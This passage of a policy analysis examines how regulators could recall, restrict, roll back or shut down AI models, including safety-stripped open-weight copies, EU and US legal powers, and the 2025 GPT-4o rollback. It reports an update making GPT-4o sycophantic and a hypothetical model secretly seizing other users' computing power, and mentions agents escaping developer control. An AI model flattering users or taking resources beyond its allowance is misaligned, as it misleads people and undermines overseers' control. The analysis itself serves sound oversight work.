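*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), is the largest count of safety-stripped language models. It lists 3,471 published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. Production rose from about 89 models a month to about 338 after a tool automated the removal of safeguards in November 2025. The totals are approximate because 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the results of keyword searches, and they omit models without an obvious label.

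Removing one page is nearly pointless because the compressed copies are in other accounts and often on other sites. But distribution is more concentrated than production. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, with 11%, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Of 1,643 software projects that used or recommended safety-stripped models, 43% mentioned Ollama, a popular tool with its own download service, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. An order to two or three services could therefore make these models much less convenient for casual users, though it would do little against a criminal who already has a copy.

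### Log4j, a flaw that people kept downloading

Ordinary software with a known fault can stay in circulation for years. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record their activity. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over a machine by getting it to record a short piece of text, and the maintainers released a fix the same month. Sonatype, which runs the main download site for Java components, reported in 2024 that about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, almost three years after the fix.

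Hardly any of those users presumably wanted the flaw, since the fix was free and the danger was to their own systems. Most of the 13% probably came from old build scripts that request a specific version number without anyone checking it. A model recall would face the same neglect, and some people would also want to keep using the faulty version.

The comparison with Log4j is too pessimistic in one respect. The download site kept the vulnerable versions available so that older programs would not break, but a model-sharing site could delete a faulty model and end all downloads from its own pages. The Log4j figure also measures new downloads, so it doesn't show how many vulnerable copies were running.

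### How a model's size affects coverage

A model has to fit in a computer's memory to run at a useful speed. Its size follows from the number of parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights, and the number of bits that store each one:

size in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users can compress them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. The table covers only the weights, but a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

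| Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A good laptop |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with eight such chips |

Most users of a trillion-parameter model depend on a company that hosts it, because few people own a server with eight data-centre chips. They could also rent a server and run the model themselves. At a hypothetical but plausible price of $2 per chip per hour, the server would cost $16 an hour, and the company renting it out may not know which model is running. Compressing the weights to 3 bits per parameter shrinks them to 375 GB, which fits in a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory that Apple introduced in 2025 for about $10,000, though the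 answers would be slower and somewhat worse. A criminal group could therefore easily afford to run the model, although its size is a serious obstacle for a teenager with a laptop.

The effect on an emergency stop can be estimated. Let h be the share of harmful use that goes through hosting companies, s the share of that hosted use which the order ends, and q the share of private use that ends because holders obey. Then:

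coverage = h × s + (1 − h) × q

Suppose that the order ends 90% of hosted use and 10% of private use. The values of h are also invented.

| Parameters | Harmful use through hosts (h) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 30% | 34% |
| 120 billion | 60% | 58% |
| 1 trillion | 90% | 82% |

The 82% figure holds only if blocked users give up. If half of the blocked users of a hosted trillion-parameter model rent a server and load the weights themselves, coverage falls to about 42%. If a third of the hosted use is on foreign servers whose owners ignore the order, coverage starts at 55% and then falls, because users of the blocked hosts can switch to the foreign ones. So for an open model, agreements with other countries' regulators may matter more than speed.

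Safety-stripped models are mostly small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the range where an order has least effect. Small models can usually do less damage, but larger models are also available without safeguards. Stokel-Walker found such versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model, on Hugging Face. He also cites a September test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

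### What an EU recall would mean for copies

The AI Act defines a recall by its aim, so an attempt that mostly fails could still count as one. A developer could delete its download page, ask other sites to remove their copies, write to every holder it knew of and publish repaired weights. The European Commission could fine a developer that refused to take these steps, but it would be hard to justify fining one only because a stranger still had a copy on a private machine.

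Under Article 93, the Commission can make its request only to providers, and people who modify a model often don't qualify as providers. The Commission's guidelines say that somebody who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less computing power than that. The Commission could therefore ask the original developer to recall a model but have no power under Article 93 over the person distributing its most dangerous version.

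Other powers could fill part of this gap. National authorities can use Article 79 of the AI Act against a company that has built the weights into a non-compliant AI system. The Digital Services Act sets out how authorities can order hosting services to remove illegal content, and a model that violates the AI Act might count as illegal content. That reading is untested, and it would not cover a dangerous model that broke no rule.

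### The argument over irreversible release

If nobody can undo a release, the obvious response is to check the model more carefully beforehand. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes suspending the release of any model that crosses a "red line" in a dangerous field until a new evaluation clears it. If evaluators discover the danger only after release, the strongest measure in the framework is a response by the wider ecosystem of sites and companies.

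The formula from the first section shows how much stricter the checks should be. Suppose a fault does one unit of harm a week, an order takes effect after four weeks, and the period is a year. The fault would then do about 5 units of harm in a hosted model with a coverage of 0.98, and about 36 in the open 27-billion-parameter model, which has a coverage of 0.34. To keep the expected harm the same, a regulator would have to require the chance of an undiscovered fault to be about a seventh as high for the open model as for the hosted one. For the trillion-parameter model, where the harm is about 13 units, the chance would need to be about two-fifths as high.

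Supporters of open release reply that this calculation ignores substitution, because one more release adds little harm if people can already download a similar model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this added harm the "marginal risk" and estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. The gap has been much smaller on some dangerous tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about biological risks, and two Chinese open models did about as well. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in finding a small marginal risk.

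The reply is persuasive for a model that only matches existing ones, as Kimi K2.7 matched the reported behaviour of Fable 5. It is much weaker for the first open model with a new dangerous ability, because no comparable model was already available to download. Small additions also accumulate. If each release increases the total risk by 5%, ten releases increase it by about 63%, even though each would pass a test that measured only its own contribution. A regulator could address both problems by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available in a given year.

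National checks would also miss much of the supply of public models. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face. An American law that delayed only American releases could lead users to choose Chinese models. Such a law would still be useful if American developers were the first to reach a dangerous ability, because it would delay the point at which anyone could download a model with that ability.

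The other argument for public weights is that they protect users from arbitrary shutdowns. The legally doubtful order against Fable 5 in June 2026 would not have affected a company running an open model on its own machines. Public weights also help when a provider's safeguards block legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems, commercial models refused to help with the analysis, so it used the open-weight GLM 5.2 instead (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026).

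Much of the AI industry opposes limits on open weights, partly for commercial reasons. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, organised an open letter against such limits. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after publication. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign, although it said it opposed a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

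Anyone who holds a model's weights can ignore an order to stop using it, whether the order is justified or mistaken. A staged release would keep some of the benefit of an enforceable stop and some of the protection against mistaken orders. The developer would offer the model through its own API for, say, the first two months, and publish the weights only if no serious fault appeared. In the example above, where the order takes effect after four weeks, the fault would appear while the model was still hosted, and the harm would be 5 units instead of 36. Users would have to wait two months for a copy that nobody could switch off. But staging would catch only the faults that appear early, and more than half of the recalls of AI-enabled medical devices came over a year after authorisation.

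## Choosing a narrower restriction, keeping services running and lifting the order

If a provider still runs its own model, a regulator can order it to block one kind of request, slow the model down or restore an earlier version instead of shutting it off. A narrower measure disrupts fewer users but often prevents less of the harm, so the choice depends on how the fault causes harm.

### From a patched filter to a full stop

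In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) catalogued these measures for AI developers, borrowing from how security teams handle computer intrusions. They sorted them into limits on particular users, frequency of use, capabilities and high-stakes uses, with shutdown as the last resort. They left out open-weight models, for which they considered such restrictions largely unenforceable.

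*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) included the framework in broader guidance for developers. In July 2026 the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework" appeared in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. The bill would make the homeland security secretary consider requiring large AI companies to be able to slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a model, or move users to an earlier version. The framework has influenced US proposals more than US rules, since the bill is not law.

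The table lists the measures roughly from least to most disruptive. The speeds for GPT-4o, Fable 5 and the country block come from real cases, and most of the other entries are estimates.

| Measure | Speed | Coverage | Cost to legitimate users | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a filter or the model's instructions | Hours for new instructions; days or weeks for a new classifier | Often high for the reported fault, uncertain for variants | Some harmless requests fail | A filter that the operator can change, and a test for the fault |
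| Disable a tool or feature | Minutes to hours | High if the harm depends on that feature, otherwise near zero | Tasks that need the feature fail | A separate switch for each feature |
| Limit the rate of requests | Minutes to hours | High for attacks that need many requests, low for a single dangerous answer | Heavy users have to wait | Accounts that are hard to multiply |
| Restrict user groups or countries | About a day for Italy's ChatGPT block; longer for identity checks | Low if VPNs or resellers offer a way around | Whole groups lose access | Location data or verified identities, and resellers that check them |
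| Return to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Nearly complete if the earlier version lacks the fault | Users lose recent improvements | A retained version, known to be safe, and machines to run it |
| Stop the model | Under five hours for Fable 5 | All copies whose operators obey | All use ends | A shutdown procedure, a list of operators and fallback models |

How much a rate limit helps depends on the type of harm. Suppose an attack needs 2,000 requests and the attacker can send 1,000 an hour. A limit of 20 an hour per account stretches the attack from two hours to 100, which gives the provider time to notice it. But an attacker with ten accounts could finish in ten hours, and the limit doesn't stop a user who needs only one answer, such as a recipe for a poison.

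A restriction on user groups can also cut off everyone except a list of approved customers. Mythos 5 came back online this way. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, however, the company rejects this option because attackers could break into the approved accounts. This approach therefore depends on approved customers keeping their accounts secure.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, suggest first finding the least disruptive measure or combination of measures that will halt the incident, then finding whoever controls those measures. They point out that blocking an address or an account may be enough to stop one criminal, but an agent that has escaped its developer's control may require several broader measures at once.

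Cutting off a data centre's electricity is slow and more drastic than anything in the table. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it quickly. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

#### When a full stop is worth its extra cost

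A regulator choosing between two measures should ask whether the broader one averts enough extra harm to justify its extra cost. As an invented example, suppose that a real fault does 100 units of harm a week. A filter patch averts 60% of this and costs legitimate users 1 unit, while a stop averts 90% and costs 20. If p is the probability that the fault is real, the stop is better than the patch when:

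(90 − 60) × p > 20 − 1

The threshold for preferring the stop to the patch is therefore about 63%. The stop is better than doing nothing above only 22%, so a regulator that never considered the patch would order stops too readily. If the fault did ten times as much harm, the 63% threshold would fall to about 6%.

This comparison assumes that the patch is ready and that someone has measured how well it works. Neither is likely in the first hours of an emergency. A short stop while the provider builds and tests a patch can then be reasonable, especially if the harm is irreversible.

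### How OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 is a well-documented case of a company returning a popular model to an earlier version without an order from any authority. An update had made GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

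The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and, for the last row, The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and, late at night, changes its system prompt |
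| Monday, April 28 | The return to the previous version begins |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users have the old version; paying users are due to get it later that day |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before each conversation. Changing it was a quick partial repair, and the full rollback then took around 24 hours. OpenAI said the new prompt reduced much of the negative impact but gave no figure. If it halved the harm, and the rollback ran steadily from noon on Monday to noon on Tuesday, the change prevented about as much harm as the model would have done in half a day without any fix. More than two days had passed before OpenAI acted.

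The rollback was slower than the shutdown of Fable 5, although it disrupted users much less. OpenAI said it took the time to keep the service stable. A shutdown requires no replacement, but a rollback needs the older version running on enough machines to serve everyone. A regulator that wants a rollback within hours would have to ask providers to keep that capacity ready, which could be expensive for the largest models.

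OpenAI's usual tests had also missed the fault. The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. A repaired model could therefore pass the same general tests and still have the fault.

A rollback doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users, and the company refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked them all. A jailbreak may also work on several generations of a model, in which case the provider has to choose between patching the model and stopping it.

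### Who gets hurt when a model goes offline

Most real withdrawals happened early, so they understate how much disruption withdrawing a model can cause. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific texts, after three days, before other products depended on them. Fable 5 was also withdrawn before other products depended on it, so the study of Claude Code users who lost it is weak evidence of what happens when many products depend on a model.

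A stop could harm hospitals even if the fault is real. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, including those caused by the fault, and its weaker replacement does so for three in 1,000. With 10,000 questions a day, the stop raises the number of dangerous answers from 10 to 30 a day. Staff might catch most of them in either case, but a regulator would still need to know how good the replacement is before assuming that the stop protected patients.

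*Security teams* lose a tool that attackers may be able to replace. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells AI models, but the June order did take Mythos 5 away from defenders for at least two weeks, while criminals using open-weight models were unaffected.

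*Firms that depend on the model* lose less the faster they can switch to an alternative. The CrowdStrike failure shows what can happen when many companies lose the same software at once, although an AI stop would not normally prevent their computers from starting.

*Users in distress* may lose a service they rely on in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged after the rollback that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Their complaints don't show how many were harmed. But a provider could easily replace the usual error message with one that explains the stop and gives a crisis line number.

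When a model is stopped, other providers have to absorb its traffic. Suppose the stopped model handled 40% of all requests, and its competitors, which handled the other 60%, can handle 30% more than their usual load. They can then serve 78% of the total, so 22% of requests fail, including some from people who never used the stopped model. Providers could reserve capacity for hospitals and emergency services, but only if they know which customers those are.

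These drawbacks strengthen the case for narrow measures. They also grow the longer a model stays in use, so a regulator has reason to act early on a fault it would probably have to stop later anyway.

### Preparing before the emergency

The cheapest preparation is to keep someone with the authority to act reachable at all hours. O'Brien and colleagues describe a model that starts misbehaving at one in the morning. By five the security team has worked out what is wrong, but the chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down. Without the plan, the company would have lost several more hours. Giving more people this authority would also lead to more mistaken shutdowns, so the plan has to specify when they may use it.

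A tested shutdown procedure has to reach every operator. If ten companies run a model and each has an independent 95% chance of responding within an hour, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. The procedure should also preserve evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the model's weights and usage records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means.

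*A customer register* lets the provider warn the right people first. O'Brien and colleagues suggest three tiers: individual subscribers, commercial customers, and safety-critical customers such as developers of mental health apps. Safety-critical customers should be warned first and have a replacement agreed in advance. Resellers would have to keep the list of their own customers. A register of hospitals and power companies that use a particular model would also interest attackers, so it needs good protection.

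A fallback can be an earlier version, another company's model, ordinary software or a person. Customers need to test it at full load, because a fallback that works for 10 requests may fail at 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues warn that contractual promises of minimum availability could pressure a provider to bring back a dangerous model, so they recommend an exception for emergencies.

*Joint drills* would show whether these measures work. In 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies, and used them to write a playbook that it published in January 2025. The playbook is mainly about sharing information, so it doesn't include measurements of how long it takes to switch off a public model. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported on the industry's own preparations for the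 worst case, but an untested plan is weak evidence of how fast a company can act.

The June order against Fable 5 was in effect an unplanned drill, and a planned one could expose the same kinds of problem with much less disruption. Software companies sometimes switch off an old service for an hour before retiring it, to see who still depends on it. Regulators could ask providers to do this with models that are about to be retired, and record how long each operator takes, which copies keep responding and how many customers' fallbacks fail.

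### Safeguards against misuse of the power

A government that can stop a model within hours can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes or silence an inconvenient service. Five procedural safeguards would make such abuse harder, but each can also delay a justified stop.

| Safeguard | Misuse it makes harder | How it can slow a stop | A way to limit the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Orders with a hidden motive | Drafting takes hours, and details could help attackers | One page with the order, full reasons within days, technical details kept secret |
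| Narrow scope | Orders that hit far more people than the fault requires | Finding the narrowest measure takes tests | Stop first, then narrow the order by a set date |
| Expiry date | Temporary orders that never end | Officials must prepare a renewal, and the provider may just wait | Renewal if there is new evidence or no repair |
| Quick review | Mistaken orders that nobody can challenge | Investigators must defend the order while still working on the fault | Keep the order in force during the review |
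| Published criteria for lifting | Demands that keep changing | The cause may not be known yet | Publish them after the order, and update them openly |

The delay is small if most of the work comes after the order. By the formula in the first section, with a 180-day period and coverage of 0.98, spending six hours on written reasons lowers the share of harm averted by about 0.1 percentage points, while waiting 14 days for a hearing lowers it by about eight. Six hours would matter much more for a fault that does most of its damage on the first day, but then officials could give their reasons by phone and write them down afterward.

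The AI Kill Switch Act has some of these safeguards. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The government would have five days to decide, and if it did not respond, the request would count as refused, so an agency could refuse without giving reasons. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no criteria for lifting them.

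Its trigger would allow the government to issue an order only after an incident had occurred outside testing, such as unintended conduct that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. A jailbreak that researchers reported before anyone used it would not count. But a "loss-of-control scenario" would qualify, and the definition includes a model that pursues an unintended goal, with no minimum level of harm. A determined official could probably fit quite minor misbehaviour into that definition.

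Defying an order could lead, after a hearing, to a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A daily penalty is a better incentive to comply than the EU's single fine, although daily revenue from a model that brings in more than about $7.3 billion a year would still exceed the maximum. Supporters quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argue that reliable emergency stops would also help companies sell AI for riskier uses.

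California may go further. In November 2026 a state report recommended requiring companies to have verified shutdown protocols and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). How well any resulting law guards against misuse will depend on its details. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

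Narrow orders need these safeguards too, and publishing the reasons is at least as important for them as for a full stop. Fewer people would notice a filter that blocked certain political questions than would notice a model's disappearance. Officials may also impose a narrow order on weaker evidence because it is easier to impose.

#### Deciding when the model can return

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority published its list of demands to OpenAI, so the company knew what it had to do and outsiders could judge whether it had complied. When an order responds to a technical fault, the criteria for lifting it should include a test for that fault, repeated by someone other than the provider.

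The number of tests needed depends on how rare the fault has to be. If testers run n independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 attempts with no successes, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A provider can run that many in a day. But the result covers only the kinds of attempt the testers made, so they should include new variants of the reported technique.

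O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. For lesser faults, a bar that high would keep a useful model offline long after the danger had become small. The regulator can reduce this problem by lifting the order in stages. It might first restore access for security teams and hospitals, then for 10% of other users for a few days, and then for everyone. If the fault reappeared at the 10% stage and went unnoticed for two days, it would do about a tenth of the harm of a full return, provided those users were typical. Attackers may be more likely than other users to volunteer for early access, so the provider should choose the 10% at random.
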